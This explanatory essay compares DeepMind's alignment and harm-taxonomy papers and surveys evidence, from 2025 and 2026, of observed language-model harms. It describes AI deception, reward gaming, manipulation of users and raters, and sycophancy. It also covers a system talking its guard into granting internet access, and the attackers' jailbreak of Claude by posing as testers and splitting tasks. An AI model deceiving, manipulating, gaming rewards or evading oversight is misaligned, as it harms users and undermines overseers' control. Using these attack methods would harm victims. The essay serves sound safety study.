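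More seriously, a system may learn the wrong goal and show it only later. If supervisors read every conversation during training, a chatbot may learn to please them instead of helping customers, and nobody could tell the difference until they stopped reading. Alignment researchers call the task of preventing this "inner alignment". Their worst case is "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well during training only as a means to some other goal. In 2021 this was a hypothesis, and Kenton and colleagues gave no example of it in a language model.

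They did have examples of *objective gaming*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. In one experiment, researchers used a program trained on human judgements to score summaries, and trained a model to write summaries that would score highly. With enough training, the model's summaries scored very well with the program but badly with people. The two negotiating programs that learned to deceive each other are another example. Their designers rewarded successful negotiation but forgot to penalise bad English, so the programs developed a language that worked well against earlier versions of themselves but that no human could follow.

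The classification has no heading for objective gaming, although researchers had observed it in a language model by 2020. The MIT repository later needed a new domain for such problems. As with poor robustness, the likely reason for the omission is that gaming is a cause of harm rather than a harm to people in itself.

### Deception and ordinary error

The chatbot that names Sydney as Australia's capital has made a false statement, but has it deceived anyone? The classification does not need to answer this, since it counts false statements as misinformation whatever produced them. Kenton and colleagues thought the difference mattered, and they adapted a definition from research on animal signals. An AI system deceives a person if:

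- the person registers something from the system, which may be its silence;
- the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and that would be appropriate if a certain thing were true;
- that thing is not true.

"Benefit" here means a higher score on whatever the system's training rewards, so the definition doesn't require the system to have intentions or beliefs. A plain text predictor that says "Sydney" gains nothing when a user believes it, so its answer is an error rather than deception. But suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and the chatbot falsely claims to have checked all the references in a student's essay. If the student believes this and gives a higher rating, the chatbot has deceived her.

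Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never remove them all. There is a good practical reason to treat deception separately, because under this definition its only cause is what developers reward in training, which they control. The definition is deliberately strict and also covers white lies that help the person who hears them.

One proposed remedy was *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, had helped invent it. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so honesty becomes the winning strategy. In theory, debate also lets a judge settle harder questions than they could by checking a single answer. Kenton and colleagues admitted that a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth, and that nobody yet knew whether debate would work with real people.

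### The main differences

| | *Alignment of Language Agents* | DeepMind's classification |
|---|---|---|
| What is studied | A system trained towards an objective | A model, its users and the society around them |
| Cause of harm | A designer's mistake in specifying the task | Unjust training text, misplaced trust, malicious users, economic inequality and others |
| Time horizon | Current systems and imagined future ones | Current systems and risks that seem likely soon |
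| Evidence | Definitions, hypothetical cases and a few experiments | Published evidence, with a label for each risk |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the person using the system | Users, the people a text describes, workers and others |
| Remedy | Better objectives and better human feedback | Better data, product design, regulation and consultation |

The two approaches differ in emphasis. Kenton and colleagues also discuss discrimination, including the statistical kind in which a model describes doctors as men too often, and Weidinger and colleagues also recommend changes to training.

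Both papers use the example of a medical chatbot that told a fictitious patient to kill himself. Kenton and colleagues treat it as harmful content, which they trace to a designer's poor choice of data. The classification lists it under material harm from bad information. Both descriptions are correct, but the first draws attention to how developers trained the model and the second to why anyone would connect it to patients.

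The standards of evidence differ more sharply. Kenton and colleagues allowed themselves to discuss future systems "even if we don't know the details of the framework". This lets researchers think about a danger before it arrives, but makes their claims hard to refute, because no existing system can count as a counterexample. The classification is easier to check, but it gives a danger less attention until somebody has documented it, as happened with manipulation.

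### A chatbot that manipulates its user

Both papers discuss conversational systems that use unfair means to change what a user thinks or does. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues compare chatbots with recommendation systems on video sites, which one study found to "induce excessive use behaviour". They worry that a chatbot could steer a conversation towards topics where people reveal private information. In their example, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the chatbot asks how she is feeling. They also describe how a fraudster or a political campaign could train a model to imitate a particular person, then try out messages on the imitation until one works.

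Kenton and colleagues start with a person who wants to do one thing and a system that "wants" her to do another. The system might flatter her, make her feel guilty, suggest that her friends would disapprove, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to stop talking to her. On their definition, a system manipulates someone if it bypasses her rational deliberation, puts her in a faulty state of mind, or penalises her for refusing, and she therefore responds in a way that benefits the system. They concede that this definition is very broad. It could cover a novel with a surprising plot or a frightening picture on a cigarette packet. But they prefer to include too much rather than too little, and they leave open whether manipulation is always wrong.

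Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to maximise the minutes people spend talking to it. A woman tells it she is going out to meet friends. If the chatbot says goodbye politely, the conversation ends. If it says her friends never listen to her the way it does, there is a 30 per cent chance she will stay another 20 minutes. That reply adds 6 minutes on average, so training favours it.

The company could try to fix this by subtracting a penalty, $P$, whenever a human rater marks a reply as manipulative. If raters catch half of such replies, the manipulative one loses its advantage only when

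$$6-0.5P<0,$$

that is, when the penalty is worth more than 12 minutes. If the rater is the woman herself, who trusts the chatbot and notices the manipulation one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 60 minutes. This is why Kenton and colleagues suggested that someone other than the user should judge the conversation. They were especially worried about systems that learn to manipulate people into giving them better ratings, because that corrupts the very feedback a developer would use to correct them.

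The alignment account works well here if the company has made a mistake. But the company may want people to talk for as long as possible, in which case the chatbot is doing what its designers intended and there is no misspecification to correct. Kenton and colleagues restricted their paper to accidental faults, so it doesn't cover a deliberately addictive product. The classification covers this case better because it lists the harm to the user whether or not the company intended it. However, Weidinger and colleagues gave manipulation a single paragraph in the 2022 paper, and the few remedies they suggested for this whole area are mostly output filters and careful product design.

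A study of users would also miss some cases. A deceptively aligned chatbot would treat the participants in an experiment well and manipulate people only after its release. To detect this before release, a developer would have to examine what the model has learned internally or search for situations in which it behaves badly. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a system that persuades the person guarding it to give it access to the internet. The guard may suffer no harm, so this case is hard to fit into a list organised around harms to people.

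### Were the approaches opposed?

At DeepMind, the same people often studied both present harms and alignment. Zac Kenton, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving wrote both *Alignment of Language Agents* and the classification. The alignment paper appeared about halfway through work on the classification, which began in autumn 2020. Jonathan Uesato commented on the alignment paper and became second author of the 2022 version of the classification. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg commented on all three papers. One aim of the 2021 report was to structure the discussion of "AI safety and ethics", which it treats as a single discussion.

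In 2017 Suleyman had assigned general intelligence to the secret ethics board and present harms to the new unit, but these researchers worked across that division. Their shared authorship makes it unlikely that the two groups regarded each other as mistaken, though it doesn't prove that the company gave both subjects equal money or influence.

Gabriel had already given a philosophical reason for joining the subjects. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, from 2020, asks what an aligned system should be aligned *with*. Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking tells his assistant to order cigarettes. The candidates that Gabriel considers would lead to different results:

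- *Instructions*: it orders cigarettes, because he said so.
- *Expressed intentions*: it orders his usual brand, which he meant but did not mention.
- *Revealed preferences*: it orders them because he buys them every week, whatever he says about giving up.
- *Informed preferences*: it orders them only if he would still want them after thinking clearly about all the facts.
- *Interests*: it suggests nicotine patches, because smoking is bad for him.
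- *Values*: it also considers what people owe one another, including his freedom to choose and the health of the children who share his flat.

Gabriel favoured the last of these. As Kenton and colleagues summarise him, the target should perhaps be societal values, or at least people's beliefs about them. He also doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and let philosophers fill in the values later. A method that works for one target may be useless for another. For instance, a company can easily record what people click on, but it has no such record of what they would want if they were better informed.

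Because people disagree about values, Gabriel looked for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, rather than a single true morality to put into machines. He considered three ways of finding such principles, including looking for points on which different traditions already agree, perhaps human rights among them. Another was the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will have in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would speak English or Javanese, for example, would have a strong reason to want language models that work well in both. This approach to alignment thus leads to a concern that the classification also covered.

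The remaining option is social choice, which means combining people's actual views, as in a vote. This sounds the most democratic, but voting can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about what a chatbot should do when someone asks about abortion:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Present both sides | Give an opinion |
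| B | Present both sides | Give an opinion | Refuse |
| C | Give an opinion | Refuse | Present both sides |

Two of the three groups prefer refusing over presenting both sides, two prefer presenting both sides over giving an opinion, and two prefer giving an opinion over refusing. Every policy therefore loses to another by a clear majority. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, and in practice that would probably be the company.

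### The dispute over present and future harm

Relations were much worse in the wider field than at DeepMind. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes recurring arguments about future risk and present harm at conferences, on social media and through public bets between researchers. It calls the two sides the AI ethics and AI safety communities but does not clearly place alignment in either. Some people treat alignment as a third camp, and others as part of one of the two.

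People who study present harms often make what *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the distraction argument. They say that speculation about human extinction uses up limited money, talent and public attention while automated systems are already treating marginalised people unjustly. At the AI Safety Summit in 2023, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios for similar reasons. Joy Buolamwini, who had spoken at DeepMind's early event on biased algorithms, made the argument in her book *Unmasking AI*.

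People who put preventing extinction first argue the reverse, because a society can compensate someone whom an unfair algorithm refused a loan, and can fix the algorithm, but nobody can repair anything after an extinction. If solving alignment takes decades and capable systems arrive sooner, work on smaller problems could take time needed for alignment. They may also object that the demands of AI ethics are too broad to act on, which *Mind the Gap!* calls the scoping argument. For example, a laboratory can train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, but it cannot abolish economic inequality.

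Both sides assume that attention given to one problem comes at the expense of the other. That is true within a team with a fixed budget, but much less clear for society as a whole, because public alarm about AI can lead to new funding and laws. The seriousness of a risk also doesn't determine where the next researcher should work. Someone who believes extinction matters most could still prefer to fund work on discrimination if a thousand people already study extinction and almost nobody studies how chatbots treat speakers of Javanese. Some work also helps with both problems. A good test for manipulation would help protect lonely users today and might later help detect a system that tries to manipulate the people overseeing it.

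The scoping argument is somewhat persuasive against the sixth area of DeepMind's classification, where the remedies depend heavily on governments, but weak against the rest. For example, removing phone numbers from training data is a much better-defined task than solving inner alignment.

Loose language on both sides makes the dispute worse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that Buolamwini moves between deadly weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly distinguishing them, and that Gomez uses "existential threats" and "long-term risks" as if they meant the same thing. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who worries about extreme risks, appears to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably in one article.

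In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the contrast between near-term and long-term research combines four questions that should be separate: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. The classification shows why, since calling some of its harms simply "near-term" hides which of these features people disagree about. "Value lock-in" involves existing models, but the harm would last for generations. The energy use of language models is certain and current, but its effects on the climate are slow. A model wouldn't need to be superintelligent to help a criminal shut down a hospital, but the result could be extreme.

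Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson rejected the division on different grounds in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but argued that the technical programme for making it safe was inadequate, because a model that perfectly obeys its developer can still do great harm if the developer or the surrounding institutions behave badly. They wanted a sociotechnical approach to safety, and did not think technologists alone should decide which risks count. The addictive companion chatbot supports their argument, since aligning it more closely with its maker's wishes would make it worse.

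In the 2025 systematic review *AI safety for everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety. They found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as making models resist malicious inputs and understanding how they reach their outputs. They concluded that the field should not be defined by existential risk, partly because this puts off people who would support safety measures for other reasons. Kasirzadeh had also worked on both versions of DeepMind's classification.

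The review shows that the subject matter overlaps, but this does not mean that the researchers cooperate. *Mind the Gap!* reports that its analysis of the field's structure found research silos, even though the two communities often study closely related things. Ethics researchers speak of transparency and safety researchers of interpretability, but both want to know why a model did what it did. Holding developers accountable and supervising very capable systems both depend on people being able to check a machine's work. *Measuring the Machine* also argues that blaming the split entirely on money and competition is too simple. Judging by the two DeepMind papers, different ideas of what counts as evidence probably have as much to do with it.

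### Two kinds of testing in one company

After 2022, the two lines of work continued at the company, and researchers in each began to borrow from the other. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which recommends testing whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes manipulation alongside cyberattacks and help with weapons. Its authors included Whittlestone, as well as Gabriel and William Hawkins, who had worked on the classification. Five months later, Weidinger and her colleagues published their plan for testing at three layers.

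*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report from 2024 led by Gabriel, treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one party too much at another's expense. By this definition, the companion chatbot is misaligned because it serves the developer at the user's expense, even though it does just what the developer asked. Weidinger and Kenton were among the report's many authors, as was James Manyika, one of the ethics unit's original fellows.

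The company's technical safety researchers defined their task more narrowly. In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divided the risks of very capable AI into four kinds. *Misuse* is a person using the system to do harm, and *misalignment* is the system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. *Mistakes* are harms the system causes without knowing it, and *structural risks* arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues concentrated on misuse and misalignment. They expected ordinary engineering practice to deal with many mistakes, and thought structural risks needed other kinds of solution. Much of what the classification covers therefore lies outside their plan: a wrong dose of children's medicine would usually be a mistake, and worse jobs would be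 a structural effect. Weidinger and colleagues, for their part, had left the distant risks to alignment researchers in 2021.

These ideas also entered company policy. According to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company issued its first rules for severe risks in May 2024 and has revised them three times. The latest version found, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026 and refers readers to the paper by Shah and colleagues for details of its safeguards. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. When a model reaches one, the company must assess the remaining risk and judge it acceptable before releasing the model.

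Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation as one of four areas where severe risks seemed most likely, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. Under the 2026 text, a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. The company still calls the level exploratory. It recommends less demanding security for such models than for those that could automate AI research, because it argues that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

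#### How researchers tested manipulation

The test behind this level comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), whose team included Weidinger and Hawkins. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, each on public policy, finance or health. Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again and decided whether to commit to an action, including one that involved money.

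The model always had a hidden aim of arguing for one side. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. This let them measure how often the model used manipulative tactics (its "propensity") separately from how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour (its "efficacy").

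How often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how often they worked. If one model uses a manipulative tactic in 40 out of 100 conversations and changes the user's mind in 5 per cent of those 40, while another does so in only 10 but succeeds in 30 per cent of them, the first manipulates 2 people and the second 3. A laboratory that only counted tactics in transcripts would therefore release the more harmful model.

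Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could manipulate when told to and could change what people believed and did. The results differed between topics and countries. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reported that the model was least effective on health and used the most manipulative tactics when explicitly told to. She cautioned that behaviour in a controlled experiment does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

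Another limit of the design is that the control group read cards while the others had a conversation. Part of any difference between them may therefore come from conversation itself, which can persuade people honestly. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this, so they call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Comparing the two conversational conditions helps, because participants in both talked to the model.

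The study draws on both traditions. The idea of a hidden aim and the question of whether a model manipulates without explicit instructions come from alignment research. The use of real people in several countries, and the expectation that results from one setting will not hold in another, are closer to the sociotechnical view. The definition of manipulation has also changed. Kenton and colleagues counted a system as manipulating someone only if the person responded in a way that benefited the system. Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to bypass a person's reasoning as harmful in itself, even if it fails.

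#### Where the framework puts manipulation

The company has classified manipulation in three different ways. *Alignment of Language Agents* treated it as an accident caused by a badly specified objective. The 2022 paper classified it as a harm of human-computer interaction. Google DeepMind's framework treats it as a form of misuse, in which the danger comes from a person who exploits the model's abilities.

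Each placement leaves out some cases. The framework's level suits a government that uses a chatbot to spread propaganda. It does not suit the companion chatbot very well, because nobody is misusing that product and an extra 20 minutes of conversation is far from severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society, but the framework includes no method for adding them up. A model that talked its guards into releasing it might fall under a separate level, introduced in 2026, for models capable enough to get round basic oversight. Google DeepMind says it deals with risks below the framework's threshold through its other policies.

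The framework also leaves the question raised by Lazar and Nelson largely unanswered, since the company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the latest revision an improvement but criticised this reliance on internal judgement and described the new governance section as thin.

When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether a competitor's model already has the same dangerous ability with weaker safeguards, because another such model would then add little risk. This is sensible for a single decision, but if every laboratory reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all the others. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its precautions will protect society only if the whole industry adopts them.

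## Which of the predicted harms have since appeared?

Weidinger and colleagues expected more of their anticipated risks to become observed ones over time. Under their 2022 definition, evidence of a risk in a language model is enough to count it as observed, even if nobody has come to harm. It is more informative to separate three grades of evidence: a test in which a model does the harmful thing, documented cases outside the laboratory, and a measurement across a whole population. On evidence from 2025 and 2026, the ten anticipated risks stand roughly as follows:

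| Anticipated risk | Highest grade reached | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly inferring sensitive information | Capability shown in tests | The people in the tests were easier to identify than most |
| Code for cyber security threats | Cases documented | What the attackers could have done without a model |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Cases documented | How much of all fraud involves a model |
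| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Cases documented, for surveillance | What happened to the people watched |
| Overreliance or unsafe use | Cases documented, mostly as allegations in court | Whether the chatbot caused the harm |
| Exploiting trust to obtain private information | Capability shown in part | Whether anyone designs chatbots to do this |
| Nudging, deception or manipulation | Capability shown in tests | Where honest persuasion ends |
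| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Effect measured at scale, for young workers | How much of it AI caused |
| Undermining creative economies | Capability shown in tests | Whether writers have lost sales |
| Unequal access to the benefits | None clearly | Who gains and who misses out |

A low grade can mean that a harm is rare or that it is hard to see.

### Putting a name to anonymous text

The 2022 paper warned that a model might guess someone's religion or sexual orientation from their writing. Models can now often work out the writer's name, which is more damaging.

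In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search over many steps, could identify 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a description of each user. The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A human investigator could follow the same clues, but might need hours for each person.

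Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easy to identify, because people who link to their own LinkedIn profile are not trying hard to hide. Every one of them also had a profile to find, and the agent's answers would be less reliable in a search where many people have none. Suppose an employer runs the same search on 1,000 anonymous accounts, of which only 100 belong to people with a public profile. If the agent finds 67 of those 100 and names the wrong person for 7 per cent of all the accounts, the employer gets 67 correct names and 70 false ones.

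Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether removing names from a text protects the person who wrote it. They had a model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five strongest of the 15 model configurations named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. Three of the models could identify 15 to 28 per cent of the people without searching the web.

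The success rate was much lower on real interviews. Wen and Li confirmed 43 matches (3.4 per cent) among 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published about people's use of AI at work. One reason is probably that the people from Reddit had publicised themselves. Another is that the real interviews came with no list of correct answers, so Wen and Li could count only the matches they could verify.

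The usual defences did not work well. The researchers masked names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose speakers models had previously identified, but at least one model still identified the speaker in 85 per cent of them. Instructing the models to respect privacy reduced their average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, so reading only the final answers would make the instruction seem more effective than it was.

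*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reviews studies in which models detected political stances and personality traits from text. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites others on depression, stress and suicidal thoughts. The ability of models to infer such traits is therefore well established. Researchers measuring the danger made the known identifications of real people in these studies, so it remains unclear how often stalkers or employers do the same.

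### Cyberattacks

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that a group was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

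People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords or removing data. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work between those decisions. The attackers got past its training by claiming to be security testers and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude also invented results, including passwords that did not work. This false information, one of the taxonomy's observed risks, made the malicious use harder to carry out.

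The 2022 paper specifically forecast malware that changes its form to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a close match. A Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If the products did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

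Criminals have used similar methods for money. One group broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents carried out nearly all of a theft of login tokens that took about 34 hours.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Most attackers still used the model to prepare attacks rather than to run them. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

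That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, used their company's own risk score, and accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. A wider problem is that most of these cases come from one company, which sells both the model and its use in defence. Microsoft provided some outside confirmation by separately describing the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests over WiFi. But nobody can rerun these campaigns without Claude to find out how much of the damage the attackers would have done anyway.

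### Fraud and surveillance

Fraud has reached the same grade, though the evidence is less detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a North Korean scheme to get jobs by deception and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. A year later, Anthropic reported a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users and an online shop for stolen payment cards.

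None of this shows how much fraud language models have added. Reported scam losses might rise because of models, but also because of better reporting or more people banking online. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

Anthropic found that people had used Claude to build surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, and that commercial spyware vendors were among those misusing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* links cases in the company's report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic also got into a dispute with the American government because it refused to allow Claude to be used for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to The Indian Express' *AI models can be used to unmask anonymous social media accounts*.

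The documented cases probably understate the problem, because Anthropic can see only what people do on its own service. A security agency can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on its own computers, where no company can monitor how it is used. Two of the five strongest configurations in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models.

### Relying on a chatbot

Evidence of over-reliance comes largely from lawsuits. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) counted at least ten by the end of 2025 against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, which runs the role-play service Character.AI. The cases concerned six adults and four minors, and seven of these ten people died by suicide.

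In one of the earliest lawsuits over harm from chatbots, Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI had contributed to the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a deep attachment to its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had hired the service's founders. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the defendants had settled her case and four others. A judge had earlier rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing Garcia's case, according to *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (Associated Press, 2026). Because of the settlement, no court will decide whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

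Other cases continue. In April 2026 a federal judge let relatives of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, proceed with a claim that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The ruling was about whether the suit could run alongside another in state court, so it does not support the family's account of what happened (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In October 2026 a Lebanese family sued OpenAI over the death of their 15-year-old son (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

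The case closest to what Weidinger and colleagues described is that of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure medicine in about 25 days, encouraged her to hide this from her doctors and reassured her about her symptoms. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner classed her death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. People with epilepsy can die this way without having changed their treatment, and Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* notes that no court has established the parents' claim. OpenAI said the case involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

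Experiments make the families' explanation more plausible. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* summarises a study published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that 11 models endorsed a user's position 49 per cent more often than people did. If people sided with the user in 40 disputes out of 100, for example, the models would do so in about 60. Among the study's 2,405 participants, this endorsement made people surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. In a *Nature* study a month later, five models that researchers had trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and endorsed more false beliefs.

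Neither study concerned deaths, and lawsuits can't show how common the harm is. In a country where 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, about 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die this way annually even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it shortly before. If it raised the risk by 1 per cent, another 100 people would die each year, but nobody could tell which 100 by reading transcripts. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to compare very large groups of similar people who do and do not use the chatbot.

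### Confiding and persuading

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes sensitive content as routine in conversations with chatbots, and warns that separate disclosures can reveal more together than a user expects. In Wen and Li's invented interviews, about half of the personal details appeared after the first answer. Their study's real interviews illustrate the risk better. An AI system asked people about their work, and Anthropic published the transcripts after removing identifying details, but the answers were still enough to identify 43 people.

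But those people knew they were taking part in research. The newer studies show that people disclose a great deal and that models can draw conclusions from it, but they don't show that products exploit users' trust to learn more.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A donation is more convincing evidence of persuasion than a changed rating on an opinion scale.

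A person who gives to a good charity after hearing a good argument has not been harmed. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing the predicted risk by telling a model to use manipulative tactics, but their results varied between topics and countries. In a different test, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Together these results show that models can manipulate, but they don't show how often people encounter manipulation in ordinary use.

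Courts may begin to treat manipulative design as an injury in its own right. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman whose mental health was harmed by features of Instagram and YouTube, such as autoplay. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* argues that the verdict, if it survives appeal, will help people who sue the makers of companion chatbots. The comparison is reasonable, but the verdict concerned social media, and a jury would still have to decide how a particular chatbot affected its user.

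### Jobs

Weidinger and colleagues doubted that there would be mass unemployment, partly because of what had happened after companies introduced industrial robots. So far those doubts look justified. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an update to their study of AI and employment, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". But they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

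The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups, not the share of exposed jobs that AI destroyed. If employment in the exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while the comparison group rose from 100 to 111, the first would be 19 per cent below the second, although only 10 jobs had disappeared. Some of those 10 might have gone anyway, for instance because technology companies had overhired in earlier years. Such a gap is still much better evidence of an economic effect than a list of tasks that a model can perform.

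The pattern also differs from the predicted division between well-paid developers and poorly paid checkers. A shortage of first jobs could harm people who would later have become the well-paid developers. The employment gap provides little evidence about the other half of the entry, the quality of work. Employment figures do not change if a customer service worker keeps her job but has to work faster, with less freedom and less contact with other people.

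### Creative work

The main court rulings on creative work have mostly been about whether companies may copy books to train a model. The harm described in the taxonomy is different, because a model's output could replace a writer's work without copying it.

Two federal judges in San Francisco addressed both questions in the same week of June 2025, and disagreed on the second. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book for roughly half a million books. Alsup rejected the objection that the model would produce competing books, and compared it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

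Judge Vince Chhabria took that argument much more seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought a model could flood the market with competing works and so weaken the incentive to write, and that this would often make training without permission unlawful. He still ruled for Meta, because the writers who sued had given him too little evidence that it was happening.

The $1.5 billion settlement therefore compensates for piracy, not lost sales. A romance novelist whose income has halved because of competition from cheap machine-written books would get nothing from such a settlement unless her own books were in the pirated library. Models could already imitate the styles of well-known authors when Weidinger and colleagues wrote, so the grade for this risk has hardly changed.

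### Access

Unequal access is the hardest of the ten to assess. The 2022 paper warned that poor or remote communities could miss out because they lacked good internet connections or computers. Nearly a third of American teenagers say they use chatbots every day, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Duffy cites, but that figure doesn't show whether the rest lack the money, the equipment or the interest. To test the prediction, a researcher would have to compare how many people in different groups use the technology and what they gain from it.

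In cybersecurity, access has spread to criminals. Anthropic says lone criminals can now run campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier, and one attacker used a victim's stolen access key to run Claude for about three weeks. Companies have responded by restricting what ordinary customers can do. Guru and colleagues describe a programme in which Anthropic checks who its customers are before letting them use its models for work that could help either attackers or defenders. These checks are sensible, but a bank with a security department is more likely to apply than a small charity. A measure against malicious use could therefore make access more unequal, much as filters against toxic language made models worse for minorities.

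### Harms that the list missed

#### Flattery

Weidinger and colleagues explained over-reliance mainly by how human a chatbot seems. The lawsuits and the *Science* study suggest another cause: chatbots agree with people too easily, which researchers call sycophancy. This agreement can encourage a person with a delusion even if they do not believe the chatbot is human or particularly clever.

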